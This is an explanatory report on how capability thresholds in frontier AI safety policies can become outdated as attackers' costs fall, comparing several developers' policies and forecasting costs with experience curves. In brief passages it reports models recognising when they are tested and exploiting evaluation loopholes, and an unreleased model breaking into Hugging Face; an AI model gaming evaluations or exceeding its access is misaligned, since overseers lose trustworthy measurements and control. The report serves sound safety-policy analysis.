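# Setting dangerous capability thresholds when the cost of causing harm keeps falling

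## Capability thresholds and the ways they go out of date

In a frontier safety policy, a developer of advanced AI models names the abilities that would make a model dangerous and promises stronger safeguards for any model that has them. Anthropic and OpenAI published the first ones in late 2023. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon have since written their own, according to *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*, published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which all six companies belong. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) counted thirteen organisations with such a policy by October 2025. The policies cover a few extreme harms, mainly chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and AI systems that pursue aims their developers never intended. They began as voluntary promises, but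 California, New York and the European Union have started to require documents of this kind, as Anthropic (2026) noted when announcing the third version of its own policy.

Developers write these policies before the danger exists. Anthropic calls the method an if-then commitment. If a model exceeds a certain level of ability, the company should introduce stricter safeguards. That level is called a capability threshold. Its wording can stay fixed for years while prices, tools and rival models change.

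### From a threat to a safeguard

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) describes four parts of a working threshold, based on Google DeepMind's practice. The first is a threat model, which describes who might use a model to cause severe harm, how they would do it, and how much damage would result. The developer uses the threat model to define the second part, the level of ability at which access to the model would significantly enhance such a person's capacity for severe harm "relative to existing tools". The third part is a test. Nobody can ethically check whether an amateur can build a weapon with a chatbot's help, so testers use substitutes, such as exam questions or trials that measure how far participants get in a difficult task with a model's help. The fourth part is a safeguard, which must be ready by the time test results reach the score that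 represents the threshold.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, includes a threshold for models that can significantly help a person or small group with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a chemical or biological weapon capable of catastrophic damage. For these models, Anthropic promises measures including classifiers (separate programs that screen requests and answers), rewards for outsiders who find ways around the classifiers, and protection against theft of the model.

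When a model crosses a threshold, the developer applies the safeguards and then judges, against a further standard, whether the remaining risk is low enough for release. A threshold can also affect what a developer does before anyone is sure that a model has crossed it. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that Astra, then an upcoming model, might meet the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold in the company's policy. Partly in response, OpenAI announced tighter security for its research environments and wider monitoring of its models' written reasoning.

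A policy could state its limit in terms of harm, which is what everyone ultimately cares about. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, give the example of a rule that the likelihood of cybercriminals causing a certain amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a certain number of percentage points. They regard such risk thresholds as more principled than capability thresholds. But the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) describes risk thresholds as hard to apply reliably, because estimates of future harm are so uncertain. Limits on the computing power used in training are easy to check but are a poor guide to what a model can do. Capability thresholds fall between these two types, and they have become the most common type for biological risks.

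A capability threshold stands in for a level of risk, but the relation between the two depends on conditions outside the model. Shah and colleagues expect developers to revise their thresholds repeatedly because an AI system is one part of a wider infrastructure that is also changing.

### Uplift, baseline, marginal risk and absolute risk

Most thresholds for biological harm concern uplift, which is how much a model improves a person's chance of completing a harmful task. Uplift is measured against a baseline, the tools and knowledge the person is assumed to have without the model. Absolute risk is the total risk to society from all sources, and marginal risk is the part that a given model adds over the baseline.

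To illustrate the differences, suppose that 100 people a year try to steal a locked bicycle in a town, and that 10 succeed with the videos already online. A new phone app then coaches would-be thieves, and 15 succeed. The baseline is the online videos, the uplift is five percentage points, the absolute risk is 15 stolen bicycles a year and the marginal risk is five. Before the videos, only four in 100 succeeded. If that older period is the baseline, the app and the videos together bring an uplift of 11 points, but the absolute risk is still 15 bicycles a year.

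Developers of AI models face the same choice of starting point. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a pre-AI baseline, such as the technology of 2023 without modern AI systems, from a post-AI baseline, which includes the most risk-enabling models already available and so moves as new ones appear. It finds that developers don't consistently specify which one they use. Other possible baselines, according to Williams and colleagues, are human performance on a task, the company's own previous model, or a competitor's model.

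There are good reasons to use marginal risk despite this looseness. Catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on circumstances, so the absolute risk from a model is very difficult to quantify, whereas researchers can at least compare two groups in a trial, one with the model and one without. Someone still has to decide how large a difference matters. Policies use terms such as "significant", "meaningful" or "material" uplift, and the Frontier Model Forum concedes that developers must use their own judgement about what these words mean.

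### Cheaper inputs

A threshold can go out of date even if its wording stays the same, because an attacker's other inputs get cheaper, the same help becomes available elsewhere, or the tests stop distinguishing between models. The table shows the first two changes in the bicycle example, with an identical app in every row.

| Situation | Attempts a year | Success without the app | Success with the app | Thefts in all | Thefts the app adds |
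|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 10% | 15% | 15 | 5 |
| Tools get cheaper and attempts double | 200 | 10% | 15% | 30 | 10 |
| A rival app offers the same coaching | 100 | 15% | 15% | 15 | 0 |

When tools get cheaper, the app's uplift stays at five points, so a test of the app would give the same result as before. But there are now twice as many attempts, so the app adds ten thefts a year instead of five. A town that had decided to tolerate five extra thefts a year would have to lower the permitted uplift to 2.5 points. More generally, the largest permissible uplift is R divided by N × D, where R is the added harm a society will tolerate, N is the number of attempts and D is the damage from each success. Cheaper inputs increase N, so the threshold has to be stricter.

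The reasoning carries over to AI because a language model mostly supplies information, and information is only part of what an attacker needs. The Frontier Model Forum cautions that informational uplift alone may not overcome practical obstacles such as access to laboratories and materials. The danger of a given piece of advice therefore depends on how hard those obstacles are to overcome, which changes over time. According to *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, the cost and technical expertise needed to develop biological weapons have fallen sharply for nearly a century. Most of that period predates modern AI. The claim includes no annual rate, so a developer cannot use it to work out when a threshold written in, say, 2023 needs replacing.

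The bicycle figures depend on an important simplification, that cheaper tools double the number of thieves without changing each thief's chance of success. In reality, an attack that requires several difficult steps may remain almost as hard when one of them gets cheaper, and the people who can newly afford to try may be less capable than those who tried already. Even when it is clear that the threshold should become stricter, how much stricter is an open question.

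Existing policies make little provision for any of this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades the policies against a list of criteria, quotes one developer as acknowledging that money "may become less of a barrier to misuse of AI" as the costs of training and adapting AI fall. The developer promises to account for such changes "as necessary" and says it may also consider a threat actor's access to restricted materials and laboratories. But the developer doesn't name any change in outside conditions that would trigger stronger safeguards, and the paper gives it 25% on the criterion that covers monitoring of the external environment.

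A safety margin might absorb some of the drift. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires one, but *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reports that developers often leave it out. The paper takes from the code several examples of what the margin should cover: improvements to a model after its assessment, tests that fail to draw out a model's full ability, and safeguards that users get around. These examples do not include the price of an attacker's other inputs.

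### The same help from elsewhere

In the last row of the table, a rival app offers identical coaching. Compared with a world that already contains the rival, the original app adds no thefts, so its maker might reasonably ask why it should keep its restrictions. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) makes this argument for open-weight models, which anyone can download. It puts the net added risk of such a model at close to zero when the model merely replicates abilities that are already cheap and accessible. Williams and colleagues found that at least six developers refer in their policies, explicitly or implicitly, to marginal risk relative to competitors. This could let a company weaken its own safeguards after a competitor releases a similar model with weaker ones. Wider availability is thus an argument for a looser threshold, while cheaper inputs call for a stricter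 one.

The argument is sound about one company's contribution, but it doesn't show that the total harm is acceptable. The town with two apps still loses 15 bicycles a year, five more than before either app existed. Williams and colleagues remark that an airline would hardly persuade a regulator to relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. They also doubt that the total would stay level, because a company can misjudge a rival's model or safeguards, and two models with different strengths may be more harmful together than either is alone. If a new model is allowed whenever it is only slightly more dangerous than the last, every release can pass while the total risk keeps growing, which the Frontier Model Forum calls "risk creep". *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that using existing models as the baseline could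 easily produce exponential growth in the overall risk.

Anthropic gives a different reason for looking beyond its own models. Its earlier policy committed it to reducing its models' absolute risk to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. It abandoned that approach in 2026, arguing that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development and the world could end up less safe. This argument concerns competition and would hold even if rivals' models were as dangerous as feared.

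Fixing the baseline at a particular year keeps it from shifting each time a new model comes out, although the Frontier Model Forum suspects that a fixed year may prove too inflexible in the long run. A fixed baseline does much less to account for cheaper inputs. A trial that gives every participant the same equipment, with and without the model, will show the same uplift whether the equipment costs a thousand dollars or a hundred. A threshold that assumes attackers already have funding, as one of Anthropic's did in 2025, has the same limitation, because the test doesn't measure how many more people fit that description when prices fall.

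If cheap modern tools enable more people to carry out attacks without a model, the gap in success between people with a model and those without may shrink. The model would then look safer even though attacks have become easier. Whether the gap shrinks or widens depends on whether the tools replace the model's help or make it more useful, which can't be determined from their price alone.

### Tests that no longer separate models

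A threshold can also fail because nobody can tell whether a model has crossed it. Suppose the town had judged apps by a quiz on types of lock. Once every app gets full marks, the town can't use the quiz to tell an app that barely helps from one that turns beginners into experts.

In February 2026, Anthropic reported that its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk from a given model was low. Passing those tests was not good evidence that the risk was high, either. The company had supported an extensive trial in a working laboratory, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution. Models have also become better at recognising when they are being tested and at exploiting loopholes in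 evaluations, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, so even a low score now needs careful interpretation.

A worn-out test is not a reason to tighten or loosen a threshold, which may still specify the right ability. The remedy is a better test or, if there isn't one, a rule for what to do when in doubt. Cheaper inputs are harder to notice, because the tests may still work perfectly while the level they are meant to detect has become too high.

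### Following a falling cost

One question for anyone who sets a threshold is whether past prices can be used to forecast how quickly cheaper inputs will make it out of date. DNA sequencing, DNA synthesis and laboratory automation all have price histories, to which forecasters could try to fit an experience curve, a standard pattern in which unit cost falls by a constant fraction each time cumulative production doubles. Forecasters would still have to turn a good price forecast into a forecast of how much easier attacks become.

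The other question is whether a stated rule can make a threshold follow that change, so that it tightens even if the developer doesn't rewrite its policy. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025) comes close to such a rule. It proposes tracking the cost of typical cyberattacks much as statisticians track inflation, using an evolving "basket of cyber goods". The proposal concerns cost changes caused by AI, but a threshold for biological harm would also have to follow costs that fall for reasons unrelated to AI.

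## The reference points written into current policies

A capability threshold compares a model with something outside it. The wording may specify who gets the model's help, how much harm could follow, which tools that person would otherwise have, or what the attack would otherwise cost. Some of these reference points, such as a calendar year or a number of deaths, stay fixed until somebody edits them. Others float, meaning that what they describe changes while the words stay the same. "Existing tools", for example, covers much more today than in 2021. Most thresholds mix the two kinds, and the mixture determines whether a threshold becomes stricter, becomes looser or stays the same as inputs get cheaper.

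### OpenAI and the tools of 2021

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels for each danger it tracks. Models at the High level need safeguards before release, and models at the Critical level also need them during development. OpenAI promises to halt further development at the Critical level until it has specified what safeguards would be adequate.

OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting this document. It had found that Astra might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, and another unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Most of the text dates from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI thinks the document no longer fits the systems the company is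 building. OpenAI does not appear to have published a replacement as of early December, so the April 2025 thresholds still apply.

A model reaches OpenAI's High level for biology and chemistry if it gives novices, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, enough help to create known threats. The help has to be meaningful compared with "unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021". The threshold specifies the actor and the baseline year, but not the cost of causing harm. Its severity comes from OpenAI's general definition of severe harm, which is thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

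The comparison doesn't depend on prices, because someone with "unlimited access" to a tool doesn't have to pay for it. If the tool's price falls by 90%, the comparison stays the same.

The wording also doesn't specify which tools the novice has alongside the model. If testers limit both groups to the tools of 2021, the result won't reflect later progress in laboratory equipment. If the group with the model also gets today's equipment, the measured effect of the model will include every improvement in tools since 2021, and the model will cross the threshold sooner. The threshold would then become stricter as ordinary tools improve, as it should, but only as a side effect of the trial's design.

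OpenAI does consider cost at an earlier step, when it decides whether to track a danger at all, before setting thresholds for it. It makes that decision using five criteria, based partly on Meta's policy. One criterion is that the outcome must be "net new", meaning that without frontier AI it can't currently be brought about at that scale, by that actor or "for that cost" using existing tools and resources, such as those available in 2021.

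"Currently" and "2021" can give different results. In the town with the bicycle thieves, suppose that a theft takes $200 of tools without the app and $20 with it, so a $20 theft is net new. Then the shops cut the price of the tools to $20, and anyone can commit the same theft without the app. If the town goes by current prices, the $20 theft is no longer net new, and the town could stop tracking the app just as theft becomes cheap for everyone. If it goes by the starting year's prices, the app still meets the criterion. The fixed date is the safer reading, but OpenAI offers it only as an example, so the criterion doesn't settle which prices to use.

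### Thresholds that depend on equipment and defences

OpenAI's Critical level for biology covers a model that can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, comparable to a novel agent in Class A, the US Centers for Disease Control's category for the most dangerous agents. It also covers a model that, once connected to tools and equipment, can complete the full engineering or synthesis cycle of a regulated or novel biological threat without human intervention.

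Whether a model meets the part about equipment depends on the state of laboratory automation. The same model might fall short one year because no available equipment would let it finish the work unaided, and meet the description the next year because a manufacturer has brought out a better machine. Since OpenAI promises to halt development at this level until it has specified safeguards, progress in another industry could in principle stop its work. A test before release can't rule out this happening in later years.

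This threshold is the clearest case in OpenAI's policy of a biological threshold that depends on technology outside AI. But it depends only on what equipment can do, not on what it costs. One demonstration laboratory with a huge budget would count as much as a cheap machine in every university, though far more people could misuse the cheap machines. So the threshold might be met well before the danger is widespread, and then not reflect the long fall in price that spreads it.

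The cybersecurity thresholds float in another way, because they depend on how well targets are defended. A model reaches the High level if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. It reaches Critical if, equipped with tools, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can devise and execute new attack strategies when given only a high-level goal. Neither definition includes a date, an actor or a cost, and the same model may no longer qualify if defenders improve their software.

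In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the first OpenAI model to meet the Critical cybersecurity threshold. In the company's plain-language version, Astra meets it "with the right tools and access". The definition doesn't include the computing cost of a cyber operation, although that cost affects how many people could afford to run one.

A second OpenAI document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, explains how the company meets its legal obligations in California and the European Union. It describes three tiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and the upper two repeat the High and Critical wording, including the reference to the tools of 2021. The bottom tier is for models that offer little advantage over publicly available information or search engines, and it has no date. As public information improves, more capable models will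 fit the bottom tier, while the tier above it will still use the 2021 baseline. Eventually a model could fit both descriptions, because it adds almost nothing to what anyone can find at the time but far exceeds the tools of 2021. The tier descriptions include no rule for choosing between the two tiers.

The middle cyber tier in this legal document covers substantial help to small organisations, an actor the *Preparedness Framework* does not name. The document also covers a model's material contribution to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage or losses from a single incident, which is far below the level of harm in the *Preparedness Framework*. Both documents state damages in dollars without a base year, so inflation slowly brings smaller real losses within their definitions.

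### Anthropic's budget and date

Anthropic's policy page, updated on December 2, 2026, still lists version 3.4 as current. That version's threshold for known types of weapon concerns significant help to people with basic technical training. It specifies the actor and, loosely, the severity, which is serious potential for catastrophic damage. It gives no date or cost, and no baseline for judging whether help is significant. The actor's abilities can also change, because what a graduate can accomplish depends on the services, equipment and software on sale, even if an undergraduate degree stays much the same from one decade to the next.

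Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is much more specific about new types of weapon. Its threshold covers a model that can replace the scarce human expertise that is "currently the primary barrier". The model would let a well-resourced team do the work, from design to deployment, for which it would otherwise have to recruit one of a small number of leading specialists. According to the footnotes, the team might have millions of dollars and support from people with recent doctorates from top international programmes, and there might be hundreds of such specialists. The comparison is with, for example, a world with access only to the best AI models of 2023. The harm would be comparable to or worse than that of COVID-19.

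The February version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gave no date for this threshold and required potential damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Anthropic revised the threshold in May to match the threat it was concerned about more closely.

The 2023 date applies only to AI models, so it doesn't hold laboratory equipment or commercial services at their 2023 level. The budget also has no base year. When prices halve, a team with $5 million can buy what used to cost $10 million, so more teams match the description even though its wording hasn't changed.

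How this affects the threshold depends on what the cheaper tools do. If they let the team manage without a specialist, the team would no longer "otherwise" need one, so a model that replaces a specialist adds less. The threshold then becomes harder to cross even as attacks become easier. If the tools remove every obstacle except expertise, a model that supplies the expertise matters more than before. "Currently" is ambiguous here as well, since it could mean July 2026, when the text took effect, or the day someone assesses a model. A date in the footnote for tools of every kind would resolve much of this.

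The same document has no threshold for cyberattacks. Anthropic describes its cyber tiers in a separate *Frontier Compliance Framework*, which it published to comply with California's SB 53, a law on transparency in frontier AI.

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is outside biology and cybersecurity, but it shows how a threshold can depend on cost. The February version referred to a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018–2024, into one. The current version drops the reference to 2018–2024. A model now qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers "at competitive costs", defined as within a factor of five. (A doubling of the pace of AI progress can also qualify, if automation is plausibly a substantial cause.) A model that could do all the work at eight times the cost of the staff would fail the cost test. If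 the price of running it halved, the ratio would fall to four and the model would cross the threshold without any new ability.

This threshold adjusts to falling costs without anyone rewriting it. That works because Anthropic knows what it pays its researchers and what its models cost to run, whereas no developer has records of an attacker's costs.

### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon

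In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compares policies from twelve developers, including Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. The 2025 versions of these four policies all rely on reference points that can change over time, though later versions may differ.

A model reaches Google DeepMind's threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats if it helps actors with low to medium resources enough to result in additional expected harm on a severe scale. The cyber threshold uses the same measure of harm. In principle, a less capable model can reach either threshold when cheaper tools increase the number of attempts, because more attempts mean more expected harm. But somebody has to estimate the harm again each time conditions change, and a developer that tests only the model will miss the change.

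Meta lists catastrophic outcomes and asks whether a model would "uniquely enable" one of them. This test is hard to meet, and cheaper inputs make it harder, because no model uniquely enables an outcome that people can reach by another affordable route. The threshold would then loosen as the world became more dangerous, as OpenAI's "net new" criterion could if one ignored the date.

Amazon compares the help a model gives with what other publicly available research and tools provide. It assumes the person being helped is a non-expert for weapons and has moderate skill for cyberattacks. Microsoft considers what a model adds to currently available tools and information, including open-weight models. Both baselines change as the available tools and information change. Neither company fixes a reference year, so neither has a stable point for measuring how far its baseline has moved.

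The table sets out the reference points of all six companies.

| Threshold | Actor and severity | Date | Cost | What floats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High, biology and chemistry | Novice; known threats | Tools of 2021 | None | Equipment used with the model |
| OpenAI, Critical, biology | Expert or no human; regulated or highly dangerous new threats | None | None | Equipment the model can control |
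| OpenAI, High and Critical, cyber | No actor; well-defended targets | None | None | Strength of defences; tools |
| Anthropic, known weapons | Basic technical training; catastrophic damage | None | None | What such people can do unaided |
| Anthropic, new weapons | Well-resourced team; COVID-19 or worse | AI models of 2023 | Millions of dollars | Other tools; the main barrier |
| Google DeepMind, weapons and cyber | Low to medium resources for weapons; severe harm | None | None | Expected harm |
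| Meta, weapons and cyber | Listed catastrophic outcomes | None | None | Other routes to the outcome |
| Microsoft, weapons and cyber | Four levels of risk | None | None | Available tools, including open models |
| Amazon, weapons and cyber | Non-expert for weapons; moderate skill for cyber | None | None | Public research and tools |

### Legal duties to review

The law now requires developers to review their policies, but not specifically to check whether prices have changed. In the European Union, the main text is the code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template for a hypothetical developer, based mainly on the code. The developer would assess its whole framework at least once a year and update it when material changes could make it inadequate. It would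 always define at least one tier of risk beyond its models' current abilities, and estimate when its models might reach the higher tiers.

The template also has the developer repeat the full risk assessment of its most capable models at least every six months. The developer may skip this if the model's capabilities, its tendencies and the settings in which people use it have not changed since the last report to the EU's AI Office. If only an attacker's other costs have fallen, all three could be unchanged, and the developer could then skip the assessment.

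Another trigger could cover the case. The developer must also reassess a model after a material change in the assumptions behind its decision to accept the risk, and these can include prices. If a developer had written that a certain kind of equipment was too expensive for most attackers, a steep fall in its price would undermine the decision and require a new assessment. The same fall would be much easier to overlook if the developer had never mentioned the price, so the duty's effect depends on how candidly the developer recorded its reasoning.

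California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to describe, in a framework, the thresholds they use to identify potentially catastrophic abilities. They must review the framework at least once a year and update it as appropriate. If they make a material change, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. They must also describe how they revisit the framework, including any criteria that trigger an update, but they choose those criteria themselves. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, similarly requires an annual review.

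Annual review limits how long a threshold can go unexamined, but a developer can meet the requirement by reading its policy, finding nothing wrong and leaving it as it was, without calculating how much conditions have changed. A developer might do this in good faith every year while small changes in price add up, because no single year's change seems large enough to act on.

The companies' own commitments to review are broader and vaguer. OpenAI periodically reviews the dangers it tracks, or does so when it learns significant new information. Anthropic publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months and must discuss the absolute risk that remains from each threat after its safeguards. It must also address any other considerations material to the risk, which could include falling costs. Anthropic must do an additional analysis between reports when a new model is significantly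 more capable or poses significantly greater risks, so a change in outside prices wouldn't prompt one. Under the policy, an outside reviewer also checks about once a year whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether its thresholds are still appropriate.

### Costs without a rule for updating them

None of the six companies appears to have named a price series, such as the cost of DNA synthesis, to follow when setting its thresholds, or to have a formula that would tighten a threshold when such a price falls. Where their policies mention costs, they either describe a situation at one moment, like the budget of Anthropic's hypothetical team, or leave the amount blank, like OpenAI's "for that cost".

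One example in METR's template comes closer. It defines a cyber tier as the ability to carry out damaging attacks autonomously at a cost comparable to or lower than that of hiring human experts for the same activities. This tier would adjust much as Anthropic's research threshold does, because a model could enter it by becoming cheaper to run. But the test METR suggests is whether a model can solve, half the time, challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. The test doesn't measure cost, so a model that solved the challenges at a hundred times an expert's pay would pass, and later price cuts wouldn't change its score. To make the comparison in the definition, testers would also have to record the cost of each solution.

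Biology has no equally convenient measure. Expert pay is a reasonable comparison for a cyberattack that consists mostly of skilled work at a computer, but a biological threshold would have to account for materials, equipment and practical skill, whose costs don't rise and fall together.

Developers could still start within their existing documents. In its legal framework, OpenAI lists market analyses among the sources for its risk assessments. It also promises to record why it considers a model's risks acceptable, including the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification may no longer hold. One of those conditions could be a specified fall in the price of a particular service. To choose the figure sensibly, OpenAI would need to forecast how fast the price will fall and estimate how wrong the forecast could be.

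## How experience curves forecast costs, and with what error

Most statistical forecasts of a technology's future cost use one of two simple rules. The first is Wright's law, also called the experience curve, which relates cost to doublings of cumulative production. Theodore Wright, an American aircraft engineer, published it in 1936 after studying the cost of building aeroplanes. The second is the exponential cost trend, in which cost falls by the same percentage every year. It generalises Moore's law, Gordon Moore's prediction that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years.

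Both rules help predict costs across dozens of technologies. But when a cost falls as fast as that of DNA sequencing, even a five-year forecast can be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

### Why the two rules usually agree

As a formula, Wright's law is

C = a × Q^(−b)

where C is the cost of one unit, Q is cumulative production (everything made so far), a is a constant and b measures how strongly cost responds to experience. Doubling Q multiplies the cost by 2^(−b). Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, estimated b at 0.38 for solar panels. Since 2^(−0.38) is about 0.77, each doubling went with a fall of 23%.

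The exponential cost trend is

C = C₀ × e^(μt)

where C₀ is the starting cost, t is the number of years and e is the mathematical constant 2.718. The yearly drift, μ, is negative when the cost is falling. A drift of −0.10 multiplies the cost by e^(−0.10), or 0.905, each year, which is a fall of 9.5%.

If cumulative production grows at a steady rate r, so that Q = Q₀ × e^(rt), Wright's law makes cost proportional to e^(−brt), which is an exponential trend with a drift of −br. Devendra Sahal pointed out in 1979 that steady growth makes the two rules equivalent in this way. Solar panels fit this closely. Their cumulative production grew at a rate of 0.318 and their b was 0.38, so Wright's law gives a rate of decline of 0.38 × 0.318 = 0.121, the same rate that Lafond and colleagues measured directly from prices.

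Cumulative production usually grows steadily even though yearly production rarely does, because one good or bad year changes a large running total only slightly. Lafond and colleagues derived an approximation in which the variance of growth in cumulative production equals the variance of growth in yearly production multiplied by tanh(g/2), where g is the average growth rate and tanh is the hyperbolic tangent. If production grows by about 10% a year, the multiplier is 0.05. A typical swing in growth, which is the square root of the variance, is then less than a quarter as large for cumulative production as for yearly production.

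### When demand changes

The rules give different forecasts when production speeds up or slows down. Suppose a solar panel costs $100 today. If cumulative production keeps growing at its past rate, both rules put the price in ten years at about $30. If that rate halves, Wright's law gives about $55, and if it doubles, about $9. The exponential trend still gives about $30 in both cases, because its formula doesn't include production.

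If AI systems led laboratories to order far more synthetic DNA, Wright's law would predict a faster fall in its price, whereas an exponential trend fitted to earlier years would not. If production does drive cost, Wright's law can also estimate the effect of a subsidy or a limit on sales, which the exponential trend cannot.

Using an experience curve to forecast the cost in a particular year also requires a forecast of production. Terzi and Nicoli (2026), in *From Sputnik to Starship*, applied Wright's law to the cost of sending a kilogram into orbit, which was $3,868 in 2025. In their central scenario, launches continue to grow at the rate of the past 15 years and the cost reaches $300 in 2040. In their most cautious scenario, which has the same experience curve but slower growth in launches, the cost falls by 75% to a little under $1,000, more than three times the central forecast.

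Forecasters also need records of past production, which often don't exist. Lafond and colleagues had to leave out DNA sequencing for this reason. The sequencing forecast below therefore uses the exponential trend.

### Tests on past data

A forecaster can test a rule by hindcasting, which means using only the data available by, say, 1990 to forecast the years after it, then comparing the forecasts with what happened. This is a harder test than fitting a curve to the complete record, because a formula can fit past data well and still forecast badly.

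In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues hindcast the costs of 62 technologies, using 10 to 39 years of data for each. They compared six formulas: Wright's law, the exponential trend, Wright's law with a one-year lag, a formula based only on yearly production, and two that combined several causes. Wright's law did best, with the exponential trend close behind. The combined formula that used time and cumulative production fit past data well, but its forecasts were so erratic that they dropped it from the comparison.

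Forecast errors differed about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas. Someone forecasting the price of DNA synthesis therefore learns more from how regular the past trend in that price has been than from the overall success of Wright's law.

Nagy and colleagues ranked the formulas but had no theory of how large the error should be for a given technology. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) supplied one for the exponential trend. They tested it on 53 technologies, making 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead, each from six years of data. The errors grew with the length of the forecast much as their theory predicted.

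Lafond and colleagues then extended the method to Wright's law and tested it on 51 of those technologies. Wright's law was only slightly more accurate than the exponential trend, and when one rule forecast too high a cost, the other usually did too. The test also favored Wright's law because the hindcasts used actual figures for later production, which a real forecaster would not have.

These tests don't show a consistent direction of error that a forecaster could correct for. In Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts, costs fell slightly more slowly than predicted over the longest periods. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of the field, describes a 2021 comparison covering six energy technologies in which costs fell faster than predicted, whether the forecasts came from experts or from either rule.

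### How large the error should be

In Farmer and Lafond's model, the natural logarithm of the cost changes each year by the drift plus a random shock. The shock is permanent: after an unexpectedly large fall, the next forecast starts from the new, lower cost. To forecast several years ahead, one takes the latest cost and applies the average past drift for each year. The variance of the error in the logarithm is

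variance = K²(τ + τ²/m)

where K is the volatility (the standard deviation of the yearly changes in the logarithm of the cost), τ is the number of years ahead, and m is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the drift.

The τ in the brackets represents shocks that haven't happened yet. Each future year adds K² to the variance, so five years add 5K². Even perfect knowledge of the drift can't remove this part of the error.

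The τ²/m term represents error in the estimated drift. The estimate is an average of m yearly changes, so its variance is K²/m, which shrinks with more years of data. But the forecast repeats the same error every year, so after τ years the error is τ times as large and its variance is τ² times as large. Error in the drift adds more to the forecast's variance than future shocks do once the forecast covers more years than the data.

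The formula somewhat understates the forecast error. When the record is short, K is uncertain, which widens the margin of error. Costs also tend to have runs of good or bad years, known as autocorrelation, but the formula treats every shock as independent. Without an allowance for autocorrelation, Farmer and Lafond's predicted squared errors were only about half as large as the real ones.

### A five-year forecast for DNA sequencing

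DNA sequencing, which reads the order of the chemical letters in DNA, fell in cost faster than any other technology in Farmer and Lafond's data. They give it a yearly drift of −0.84, which is a fall of 57% a year, and a volatility of 0.83. Their record has 13 yearly observations, so it contains 12 yearly changes.

Over five years, the drift in the natural log of cost adds up to −4.2, so the central forecast is a 67-fold fall in cost (e^4.2 ≈ 67). Ignoring autocorrelation, the variance is 0.83² × (5 + 25/12), or 4.88, so the standard deviation is 2.21. One standard deviation therefore means multiplying or dividing the forecast by e^2.21, or about 9, which gives a range from about a 7-fold fall to a 600-fold fall. The true figure should be within this range about two times in three.

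The observations come from the National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), a US government body that has tracked costs at the sequencing centres it funds. *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve*, by Wetterstrand and LoTempio, gives a cost of $5,096 per human-sized genome in October 2013, when Farmer and Lafond's record ends. The central forecast for five years later was about $76 in 2013 dollars. The recorded cost in November 2018 was $1,232, about 16 times the forecast.

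The cost had thus fallen only about fourfold, or slightly more after inflation, which is outside the range of 7-fold to 600-fold. The formula gives about a one in ten chance of a fall this slow or slower, so the miss isn't extraordinary. Farmer and Lafond's allowance for autocorrelation widens the range to between about 4-fold and 1,200-fold, which just includes the recorded fall. The result is consistent with the error formula, but a range that wide is of little use for setting a threshold. A developer that had relied on the central forecast alone would have tightened its threshold far too much.

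The fall was also uneven. By October 2015, the cost had dropped to $1,245, not far above the trend, and three years later it was almost the same.

The price trend for solar panels was slower, and it gave a much better forecast over twice as long a period. Farmer and Lafond give solar panels a drift of −0.10 and a volatility of 0.15, based on 34 observations. The five-year forecast is a 1.6-fold fall, with a range from 1.2-fold to 2.4-fold. The same trend predicts a 2.7-fold fall over the ten years from 2013, when the price was $0.82 per watt. Terzi and Nicoli put the 2023 price at $0.31, a 2.6-fold fall before adjusting for inflation and a somewhat larger one after.

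### Faster falls and larger errors

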